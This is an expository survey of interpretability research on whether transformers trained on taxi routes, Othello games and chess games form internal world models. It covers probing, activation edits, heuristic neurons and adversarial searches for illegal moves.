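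where noise means all the other activity in the same part of the space. W overtakes T if the noise favours it by more than 0.33s. At a strength of 450, typical of the routes Beckmann and colleagues measured before a continuation began, T leads by about 150, roughly three times the usual noise along one direction. At a strength of 200, the lead shrinks to 66. A weaker signal therefore makes the same amount of noise more dangerous.

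The harm from confusing two intersections depends on which intersections overlap. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network places intersections with the same legal moves, or affordances, close together, which they call affordance packing. Of all intersection directions, 91.4% are closer to the average of their own legal-move group than to that of any other group, and for 61.0% the most similar direction belongs to an intersection with exactly the same legal moves. On the four-intersection street, B and C have the same legal moves and would be packed close together, so a network that mistook C for B would still allow both legal moves and no others.

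*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes other networks in which features that tend to occur together share directions, so that interference reinforces the signal. Two taxi positions never occur together, so any benefit from overlap must come from making confusions less harmful. Affordance packing may begin as a by-product of learning, though. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training. After 3,000 of 300,000 updates, the complete set of legal moves was correct for 98% of intersections, when only 22% of intersections were reliably readable. The network first learned groups of intersections with the same exits and later separated their members while keeping most of the grouping. Vafa had earlier criticised a similar grouping of Othello boards, but here it coexists with a detailed map.

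### From a weak signal to an illegal turn

Most failures begin on long trips to distant destinations. In what they call the stress test, Beckmann and colleagues generated rides between random pairs of origins and destinations, like those behind the impossible street map. States where the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left make up 0.1% of ordinary held-out rides and 5.4% of stress rides, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal moves in the stress rides.

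In such states the network encodes the taxi's position more weakly. Beckmann and colleagues took 800 partial rides and changed only the destination, from one nearby to one 30 to 69 moves away. The position signal weakened in 86.5% of cases, although the taxi was in the same place and had made the same moves. They cannot explain why this happens. Changing the destination also makes the moves already made less probable, so the test does not isolate the effect of distance.

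When the signal is weak, noise can make the reading for a wrong intersection higher than the reading for the right one. This error, called a slip, happens at 1.52% of steps in the stress test. If the wrong intersection has the same exits, the taxi continues legally, and the window of past positions often corrects the error. The reading returns to the true intersection within five moves after 67.8% of slips. If the exits differ, the network may choose a move that is legal only at the wrong intersection. On the little street, a taxi at D that the network places at C could be told to go East and drive off the end.

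An intervention supports this account. In 400 healthy states late in rides, the team strengthened a wrong intersection that was already partly active. At three increasing edit strengths, the network's top move became illegal in 18%, 42% and 48% of cases, and all of these moves were legal at the wrong intersection. A random edit at the highest strength produced illegal moves in 12% of cases.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves from the stress test into types.

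| Type | What the activations contain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | A wrong intersection reads strongest, and its direction is unlike the true one | 28.7% |
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection reads strongest, and its direction resembles the true one | 24.7% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection reads strongest, but another strongly active one permits the illegal move | 23.9% |
| Give-up | A signal for ending the ride is active alongside a noisy position | 16.2% |
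| Unlucky draw | Illegal moves had a total probability below 0.1%, but the sampling picked one | 6.0% |
| Unclassified | None of the above | 0.5% |

Just over half of the illegal moves, the first two types, follow a clear misreading of the position. The evidence that interference causes the silent slips is weaker. A move can count as a silent slip if it is legal at any of the twelve most active wrong intersections. For these cases, a random intersection permits the move 32% of the time, so twelve independent random ones would include at least one match about 99% of the time. Nearly any illegal move made while the true intersection still read strongest would therefore have counted. Better evidence is that the single most active wrong intersection permits the move in 55% of silent slips, so interference probably causes many of them.

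The model doesn't recover within five moves from about a third of its slips. This supports the objection that the isolated wrong labels in the map-drawing control did not imitate this kind of error.

### Detours and compression

Beckmann and colleagues re-ran the hardest detour condition, adversarial detours at 75%, and found that a single forced turn had no distinct effect on the position signal. But repeated forced turns drive the taxi away from its destination and produce histories that are very improbable under the training data, and the signal is weak in both conditions. States with at least 40 moves made and 20 remaining make up 32.3% of the steps in detour rides and 0.4% in ordinary ones. The illegal moves fall into the same types as before, but full corruption rises to 49.0%.

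Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 compression pairs, of which 94 failed. Yet the network's activations gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair at the point where the routes met. The failures arose later, somewhere in the continuations. To check this, the team fixed 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination.

| Moves to destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
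|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Half of the trips in the training data were at most about nine moves long, and at these distances the network passes the test on almost every pair. The original test draws destinations uniformly from the whole city, so most of its pairs involve far longer trips. The score of 0.50 is an average of near-perfect agreement on short trips and frequent disagreement on long ones.

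The compression score can also be misleadingly high. After 200 updates, the smaller network scored 0.404, although 98% of its stress rides left the street map. It got this score because it continued both histories with the same nonsense. The score had dropped to 0.000 by 1,500 updates, then climbed to 0.484 as the network learned to navigate. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a high score is informative only for a network that already performs the task reasonably well.

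### How much the correct position repairs

If the network has a good map but its estimate of its position is sometimes wrong, supplying the correct position should fix its behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection at layer 11 after every move and repeated all three tests.

| Test | Original | With position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
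| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Successful detour rides | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The last column is derived from the other two. Reinforcement works well against illegal moves on long trips but leaves three quarters of the detour failures and nearly two thirds of the compression failures. This shows that lost position is a cause of all three kinds of failure, but not that it is the only one. The edit may also not fully restore the position, since it adds a fixed amount at one layer and does not remove the noise. Beckmann and colleagues found that clearing the noise, or raising a weak signal to a healthy level, reduced the probability of illegal moves in every failure type.

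Some failures have little to do with the map. Of 3,000 long stress rides, 2,411 ended at the destination, 383 ended elsewhere or reached the length limit, and the remaining 200 or so included an illegal move. The 383 had a median length of 99 moves, and the network's arrival signal was active in only 13% of them. Training routes never exceeded 100 moves, so the network may have learned that rides end around that length. It also stopped in the wrong place in 10.7% of detour rides.

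The smaller network's results are harder to reconcile with the account of compression. It was trained on the same random walks, but for six passes instead of one. It slips about a third as often in the stress test and completes 77.5% of detour rides, yet its compression score is 0.523, almost the same as the large network's 0.524. If compression mainly measured lost positions, the smaller network should have scored better. The compression test's strictness may hide some of the improvement, but Beckmann and colleagues' explanation is better supported for illegal moves than for the compression score.

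### The two shortest-path models

The defence of the random-walk model does not extend to the other two. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three networks.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
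| Next intersection, by probing | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Complete set of legal moves correct | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error of the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

The first row seems to contradict the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose probes found the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both shortest-path models. The measurements differ because Beckmann and colleagues use average directions and count an intersection only if the reading is right in nine visits out of ten. On the shortest-paths model, a trained probe read the position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the average directions. Yet the probe's directions were worse for teleportation, succeeding in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the average directions. These activations therefore contain more information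 about the position than the 12.7% suggests, but the network seems to make limited use of it. The caveat about distinction recall also applies to the low score for legal moves, because a good predictor of shortest routes gives little probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way.

All three networks, however, have a fairly accurate compass. On ordinary trips, the two shortest-path models may get most of the way by combining this sense of direction with familiar stretches of route. Their low scores on the street tests agree with the original finding that they lack a usable map, and no hidden ability offers another explanation for their collapse after one or two detours. Training on random walks produced a good map in both the large and the small network, so the content of the routes apparently mattered more than network size.

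### Whether a misread map is a coherent one

Whether the random-walk model has a world model depends on the definition. Li and colleagues define a world model as a simple function from activations to the state of the world. The network has learned one in this sense, and teleportation shows that it is causal. The street tests extend this finding to transitions, with some gaps. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by the sequences a network accepts, so a network that accepts an illegal turn has not recovered the map, whatever its activations contain. The same network can therefore meet the first definition and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Beckmann and colleagues as of early December 2026, but their definition implies this response.

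A faulty map and poor tracking of position both get a passenger lost, but fixing them requires different changes to the network. The distinction also matters to the necessity claim, because the random-walk model, which looked like the best candidate for competence without a world model, contains most of one.

Extracting such a map would be harder for an unsurveyed city, which is what Vafa and colleagues hoped to do. Beckmann and colleagues computed their directions by averaging over visits to known intersections, so they needed the taxi's true position at every step, and therefore the street map. Without that map, a researcher would have to discover the intersections from unlabelled activations or rely on the routes, which imply streets that do not exist.

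## Othello: a readable board computed by many local rules

A network trained on random Othello games gets almost perfect scores on the compression and distinction tests that the taxi networks failed. Researchers have also found a readable copy of the board inside the network, which it seems to compute with many narrow rules. Othello is therefore a good test of the common inference that a system built from heuristics has no world model.

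### The game and the network

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns over all the discs caught this way. A player without such a move passes.

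Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, wrote each game as a list of up to 60 tokens, one for the square played on each move. The tokens do not record the discs' colours. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so the legal options at move 40 can depend on many of the earlier moves.

Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. They trained one copy on about 140,000 real games, many from championships, and another on 20 million synthetic games in which a program chose at random among the legal moves. The name Othello-GPT usually refers to the second copy, which has no strategy to learn because the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

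The network's most probable move is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves is higher than this rate suggests. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that this total grows as the board fills up and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

### A board in the activations

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Li, Hopkins and colleagues then changed the activations until the probes' output matched a slightly different board. The network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

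The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the common concern that an elaborate probe may compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) weakened this objection by training linear probes with different labels, classifying each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were more than 99% accurate from about the middle of the network onwards, and adding a probe's direction to the activations was enough to change the network's representation of the board.

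Labeling discs "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white" matters because the players alternate. If the network has a direction for "mine", that direction means "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. A linear probe for "black" that has to work on every turn can't use that direction, but a nonlinear probe can combine it with information about whose turn it is.

Nanda wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network had "learned to model the underlying process that generated that data". The probes alone support the narrower claim that the network represents board states, not that it models the transitions between them.

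Two later controls strengthen that narrower claim. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that their probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, so the network has no second linear copy of the board. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) tested how much of the board a linear probe could recover from the raw list of moves. On a scale where 0 means guessing each square's most common content and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.792 on the raw moves and 0.975 on the network's activations.

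### When the board can be edited

Brodjian and colleagues also tested edits that flipped one disc in the network's internal board after a 20-move opening. They compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the old and new boards, using an index that runs from −1, a match with the old board, to +1, a match with the new one. Three editing methods scored between +0.81 and +0.83. The methods worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain if the network only recalls familiar positions. Single-layer edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed after the sixth, so the network seems to compute the board by its middle layers and then use it to find the legal moves.

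The team then trained the same network on simpler games. In one, discs never turn over and every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but no edit worked. Training does not push the network to represent colour separately from position, because doing so would never improve a prediction.

In another variant, discs never turn over but legal moves still depend on their colours. Edits along the probes' directions failed there too. The network can get each disc's colour directly from the list of moves, so it may never need to represent the whole board. Brodjian and colleagues explain these results with a probabilistic analogue of the equivalence classes in the Myhill-Nerode theorem. A perfect predictor only has to distinguish histories that lead to different futures, and those distinctions may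 be coarser than the state of the game. They suggest that complicated rules leave fewer shortcuts, which makes the network more likely to represent the full board.

Legal play alone is weaker evidence that a network represents the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a network with one layer and one attention head can learn to play, but editing the represented board had little effect in their shallow networks.

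### Other networks

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, both from scratch and after pretraining on text. When trained on all the synthetic games, each predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on text often made the results worse. The table shows the error rates of GPT-2 trained from scratch.

| Training games | Real games | Synthetic games |
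|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | n/a | 13.6% |
| 2 million | n/a | 10.4% |
| All | 5.6% | below 0.1% |

When the models had to produce two moves at once, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% on synthetic games and between 21.9% and 37.2% on real ones. If errors on each move were independent and occurred at the one-move rate, the error rate on synthetic games would be less than 0.2%, so the second move is much harder for these networks.

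To compare the networks' internals, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one network's activations to another's. The activations matched closely, and they regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. I find it weaker in one respect, because they compared the last layer, which has to carry the prediction of the next move. Networks that all predict legal moves correctly should look similar there whether or not they computed a board on the way.

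### One rule on four squares

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tried to work out how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. Their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics, in which each rule covers only a small part of the board.

The rules are in the network's neurons. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 of them. A neuron becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, and it then adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream. Lin and colleagues found that neuron 421 in the second layer follows this rule:

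If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The letters stand for rows here, so the four squares run down one column from the edge of the board. Suppose Black has just played A4. White moves next, so "theirs" means black.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | What happens in the column | Effect of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | B4 and C4 turn black | marks all three as theirs, correctly |
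| white, white, empty | nothing turns over, because A4 was legal along another line | marks all three as theirs, wrongly |
| empty, white, black | nothing turns over | none, because the neuron stays inactive |

A case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, checked the rule in 50 games. The neuron was inactive in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty and active in the other 44. In seven of those 44, its output was wrong for at least one of the two squares. Later layers corrected all of these errors by the fifth layer.

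The case study also traced some of the inputs to neuron 421. One neuron in the first layer detects a move to A4 and activates neuron 421. Three attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) carry information about whether anyone has already played B4. If nobody has, another first-layer neuron suppresses neuron 421. The corresponding check for C4 has not been traced.

Even this neuron has only a limited effect. At one move in the first game studied, the network's reading of C4 went from undecided to "theirs" between the first and second layers. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the change, and two other neurons that respond to similar situations supplied about another 30%. The signal that A4 had just been played accounted for about 60% of neuron 421's activity, so the simple rule explains 20% to 25% of the change (0.37 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). The rule also applies only to these squares,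 and the neuron does nothing for the same arrangement one column to the right.

### From the board to the legal moves

The network also needs rules for finding legal moves on the board it has computed. A move is legal if some line from its square contains one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 such patterns that fit on the board, 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals.

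They found 610 neurons that detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.99. Each of these neurons responds only to patterns that make one particular move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons cover 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and counting all neurons raises the coverage to 90.6%.

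Ablating these neurons (switching off their contribution) in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding legal move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, ablation increased the move's probability by 15%. The last layer therefore seems to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too much, perhaps because the training data favor equal probabilities for all legal moves.

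Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. They may help because some squares, such as corners, are very unlikely to be legal early in the game. The board state decoded from the model also changes back and forth across the first five layers, as one would expect if the model were adding up rules that are often right and offset one another's errors.

Lin and colleagues called their report interim. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, and they had not rebuilt the network from its rules, which would be a much stronger test. They also wondered whether Othello-GPT is so large for its task that it can memorize rules that a smaller network would have to replace with something more general.

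### How many neurons follow readable rules

Singh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 project, automated the search. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree, using at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons that fit this well were most common in the sixth and seventh layers. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced these neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when the neurons were removed.

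A finer test found a weaker effect. For each square, the team picked two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 in control cases, where only the other pattern did. Outside the middle 16 squares, the probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the control cases. The neurons matter for the patterns they detect, but the network usually still predicts the move without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms are involved.

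In *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, Maar (2025) studied how the network tracks the board. Most attention heads attend to either the current player's moves or the opponent's. Maar proposed that they copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism gave the same colour as the real attention layers 81.8% of the time.

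The neurons would then only have to place the new disc and turn over the captured ones. Maar listed rules for this, each specifying a square, a direction and a number of discs, and matched neurons to these rules. For each move, Maar kept the neurons whose rules applied and set the rest to their average activity. This predicted the network's updates no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers where many neurons had matched. Maar calls the result "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons follow readable rules, and warns that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code may have contained a bug.

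These two results concern different halves of the computation. Readable rules describe many of the neurons that find legal moves once the network has computed the board. There is much less evidence that such rules also describe how the network computes the board, and neuron 421 is one of the few examples that anyone has traced in detail.

### Several rule sets in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained the same kind of transformer on pairs of games. If the network were only a set of unrelated rules, it might learn a separate set for each game. One variant, NoMidFlip, turns over only the two end discs of a captured line. In DelFlank, captured discs disappear, and a new disc only has to touch one of the player's own. Iago is standard Othello with scrambled square names. Every network scored above 0.98 on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

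The networks represented the board in largely the same way for both games. Editing the board in one game with probe directions from the other worked almost as well as using that game's own directions. For standard Othello and Iago, the two sets of probe directions at first looked unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03. After a single rotation in each layer, the average cosine was 0.98. Random directions rotated in the same way reached 0.68.

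The same moves can be legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but leave different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that determines which game's rules the network applies. They steered this circuit on sequences that fit both games and measured how the network divided its probability among moves legal in only one game. Steering towards standard Othello raised that game's share from 48% to 68%, while steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

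The network does not always track both boards. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network had almost no training examples in which tracking the DelFlank board would have helped. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves.

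This shared board makes it hard to describe the network as a set of disconnected tricks. However, Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games in one small architecture, and their definition of a world model covers only states.

### Random games and championship games

Compression and distinction also test transitions, because they are measured over continuations of many moves. Vafa and colleagues applied them to both of the original Othello networks, which had performed similarly on the next-token test and the state probe.

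| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves, as in the taxi detours. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal.

| Replacement | Network | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
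|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random | Synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Lowest-ranked legal move | Championship games | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Lowest-ranked legal move | Synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

At a 1% replacement rate, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one replacement, and about a third of the championship network's games failed. The network had apparently learned to continue games between good players and failed after one strange move, much like the shortest-path taxi models. Such moves are common in random games.

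The championship network's distinction recall needs the same caution as the shortest-path models', since experts avoid many legal moves. Its compression score is harder to explain away. The order of the opening moves might reveal something about the players and so justify slightly different predictions for the same board, but the network failed on practically every pair of move sequences.

The comparison does not prove that random play is the cause, because the synthetic network was trained on more than 100 times as many games. Yuan and Søgaard report that GPT-2 still made illegal predictions 13.6% of the time after training on 200,000 synthetic games, which suggests that the number of games could matter a lot. Training a network on 140,000 synthetic games would help separate the effect of random play from that of the number of games.

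The near-perfect scores are also little evidence about whether the network would recognize the same board after two different 40-move histories. To find two histories with the same board, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in at least two of them. Random games diverge quickly, so almost all of these boards must be opening positions, although the continuations tested from them ran to the end of the game.

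### Whether a bag of heuristics can be a world model

Othello-GPT seems to compute its board with narrow rules, and it behaves almost exactly as a coherent model of the game would. Its use of heuristics doesn't show that it lacks a world model, because what information a network has is a separate question from how it computes that information. The 2025 definition of a world model by Li and colleagues places no condition on how the network computes the board. They cite the Othello network as one that has a world model and still uses brittle heuristics, so the world model only partly explains its behaviour.

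A transformer's structure also gives a reason to expect local rules. An ordinary program would keep a board and update it after every move, which can take 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. The network also cannot update the finished board from the previous move, because it finishes that board only at a late layer, by which point it must already have most of the current one. Readers of Lin and colleagues' work pointed out that each layer therefore has to work with unfinished earlier boards, which are probably but not certainly right. Rules that make a good guess and correct it later suit this situation well, and Maar's attention heads appear to do something similar.

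One reader compared the network to an electronic circuit that adds numbers in a few parallel steps. Each gate performs a simple logical operation, so examining gates one at a time would not reveal the addition algorithm. Similarly, a program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops would look like many local checks if a machine ran all the iterations at once.

Complexity theory uses the notion of uniformity to separate such circuits from arbitrary collections of gates. A circuit takes inputs of a fixed length, so adding longer numbers requires a larger circuit. A family of circuits is uniform if a single program can generate the circuit for every input length. That program is a short description of the circuits, which is hard to see from the individual gates. Othello-GPT handles only one board size, so uniformity applies to it only by analogy. The analogous question is whether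 a short description could generate its rules.

For legal moves, the answer is at least partly yes, because the one-sentence rule of the game generates all 1,036 patterns. A network that detected every pattern without error would follow that rule exactly on this board, however many separate neurons it used. The neurons that Lin and colleagues found cover most of the patterns, and the gaps may be partly due to their method.

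Nobody has shown anything comparable for the updates to the board. When Maar matched neurons to a systematic list of rules for flipping discs, most rules had no neurons or only a handful, while a few had a great many. This unevenness suggests that the model learned the rules case by case, although rules spread across several neurons would produce the same result in this test.

A bag of rules can therefore amount to a coherent world model if the rules cover the cases that occur and correct one another's mistakes. Where the rules leave gaps, the network should fail on rare arrangements that a simple program would handle. Lin and colleagues suggested that this might explain Othello-GPT's few illegal predictions, but they left studying the errors for later work.

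## Chess: legal moves until an opponent looks for errors

Ordinary test games will seldom expose gaps in the rules a network has learned, but an opponent that searches for them may. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built such opponents for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* and tested them on 24 transformers trained to predict moves. In ordinary test games, the 12 networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Against one version of the strongest opponent, 20 of the 24 networks made illegal moves in more than 90% of games.

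### Soundness and the search for errors

Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) the move the model makes. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid sequence s after which a legal move exists.

This is a weaker requirement than recovering the DFA, because the model only has to make a legal move, not accept every legal move. On the four-intersection street, a model that outputs East at A, B and C and West at D is sound, even though it never outputs West at B. The definition also doesn't use the threshold ε that complicated the taxi results.

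Nobody can check every chess game, so Balogh and Jelasity use an opponent to search for counterexamples. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. The network plays Black and always makes its most probable move. The opponent wins the test if the network makes an illegal move or declares an unfinished game over.

The strongest opponent, which they call the Illegal Move Oracle, looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, it runs the network on the game as it would stand after a and finds the most probable illegal reply b. It then plays

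a* = the legal a that maximises [ the highest M(b | s, a) among all illegal b ],

where M is the probability the network gives. Suppose that the likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 0.02 after one White move and 0.6 after another. The oracle plays the second move, and the network replies illegally.

The comparison includes four weaker opponents. One plays random legal moves, one plays the legal move the network ranks highest for White, and one plays the lowest-ranked legal move, as in the adversarial detours. The fourth plays the move after which a probe's reading of the board is least accurate. Because the network and most of the opponents are deterministic, each opening leads to a single game, so the team started from 1,000 different openings from the training games, each ten moves long, counting each player's turn as one move.

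### Six datasets and four objectives

All 24 networks have 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The team trained four on each of six datasets: three sets of random legal games, 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games between the chess engine Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

One network in each group learned to predict the next token. Another learned to predict all legal moves, giving equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece and then to every square that piece can reach. The other two had the same objectives but were trained jointly with a linear probe that reads the board from the last layer. The table covers only the networks without the joint probe. Its last two columns give the share of games in which each opponent succeeded.

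| Training games | Objective | Legal moves in test games | Random opponent | Error-seeking opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | Next token | 96.34% | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| 500,000 random | All legal moves | 95.39% | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 2 million random | Next token | 99.14% | 0.854 | 0.999 |
| 2 million random | All legal moves | 98.62% | 0.931 | 0.999 |
| 10 million random | Next token | 99.86% | 0.673 | 0.994 |
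| 10 million random | All legal moves | 99.85% | 0.874 | 0.967 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | Next token | 96.40% | 0.823 | 1.000 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | All legal moves | 96.71% | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| 8 million Stockfish | Next token | 99.77% | 0.149 | 0.644 |
| 8 million Stockfish | All legal moves | 99.91% | 0.913 | 0.985 |
| 16 million human | Next token | 99.85% | 0.107 | 0.481 |
| 16 million human | All legal moves | 99.98% | 0.914 | 0.951 |

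The error-seeking opponent in the table is a variant of the oracle that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. The original oracle succeeded in 97.2% of games against the network trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games. Its success rate was about the same (97.6%) when that network was trained jointly with a board probe.

About half of the 97.2% are false endings, in which the network predicted the end of the game too early, and most of the rest are illegal moves. False endings break the rules, and this network can't have learned them from resignations, because every random game ended in checkmate or a draw under the rules. About 70% of the human games, by contrast, ended early, usually because someone resigned after a blunder. When the network trained on them played against its own top-ranked moves, it failed in 28.7% of games, and false endings made up 21.2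 of those percentage points. Some of these false endings may be good predictions of when people resign.

### Games longer than any in training

No training game had more than 150 moves. Many of the networks, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves, become very unreliable as soon as a game passes that length. This inflates some of the opponents' success rates. The human-game network trained on all legal moves failed in 91.4% of games against random moves, but those games averaged 132 moves after the ten-move opening, so many of the failures must have come near the limit.

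Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract representation of the board, which would not depend on the length of the game. GPT-2's position vectors could also explain the result. The model adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the end of the longest training sequence. Those vectors could disrupt a network that had tracked the board well until then.

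A second set of 24 networks helps separate the two explanations. They use the LLaMA architecture, which encodes position by rotating the activations instead of adding a learned vector. Some could still play legally after move 150, particularly those trained on all legal moves, but their failures also clustered around that length. They were also less sound overall. The oracle beat the LLaMA next-token network trained on human games 65.9% of the time, and its GPT-2 counterpart about 38.5% of the time. The learned position vectors therefore seem to explain at most part of the problem.

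### Why networks trained on human games look sound

The 38.5% success rate is among the lowest the oracle achieved. Balogh and Jelasity attribute it to the training data. A network that imitates good players puts most of its probability on a few strong moves, which keeps the game close to familiar ones. Next-token prediction on such games also can't teach the network to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since both are rare.

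Winning early may also help the network avoid errors, because shorter games offer fewer chances to make one. Its games against random moves lasted only 50 moves on average after the opening, and 89% of them contained no error, so most probably ended in checkmate. A network trained to give every legal move the same probability is not trained to prefer winning moves, and its games often continue to the 150-move limit.

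The team replaced the openings with random legal moves so that this network would face unfamiliar games. The table shows how often each opponent then succeeded.

| Opening | Oracle | Random moves | Network's own favourite moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | about 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.287 |
| 20 random moves | 0.667 | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| 40 random moves | 0.785 | 0.360 | 0.244 |
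| 60 random moves | 0.864 | 0.495 | 0.351 |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the abstract rules of chess. But even after 60 random moves, it still completed 65% of games without an error when White played the moves it ranked highest. The random openings also differ in length from the original ones, and there was no test with equally long openings from real games.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, controlled for game length in a different task. They trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network, which update a running memory after each move, to output the exact board throughout 10 million human games. A position counted as wrong if even one square or move counter was wrong. The largest networks got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions right in new human games, 96.6% to 99.0% in random games cut to the same lengths, and between 61% and about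 80% in full-length random games. Unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar lengths therefore both cause errors, even in networks trained directly to track the board.

Networks can apply the rules much more reliably in strange positions if they don't have to track the board. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) gave a 270-million-parameter transformer the current position as its input. Its training data excluded every position with extra queens or other surplus pieces, yet it still moved legally in 97.2% of such positions. It also moved legally on 90.2% of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. No opponent searched for this network's errors, but the results suggest that poor tracking causes many of the failures after random openings.

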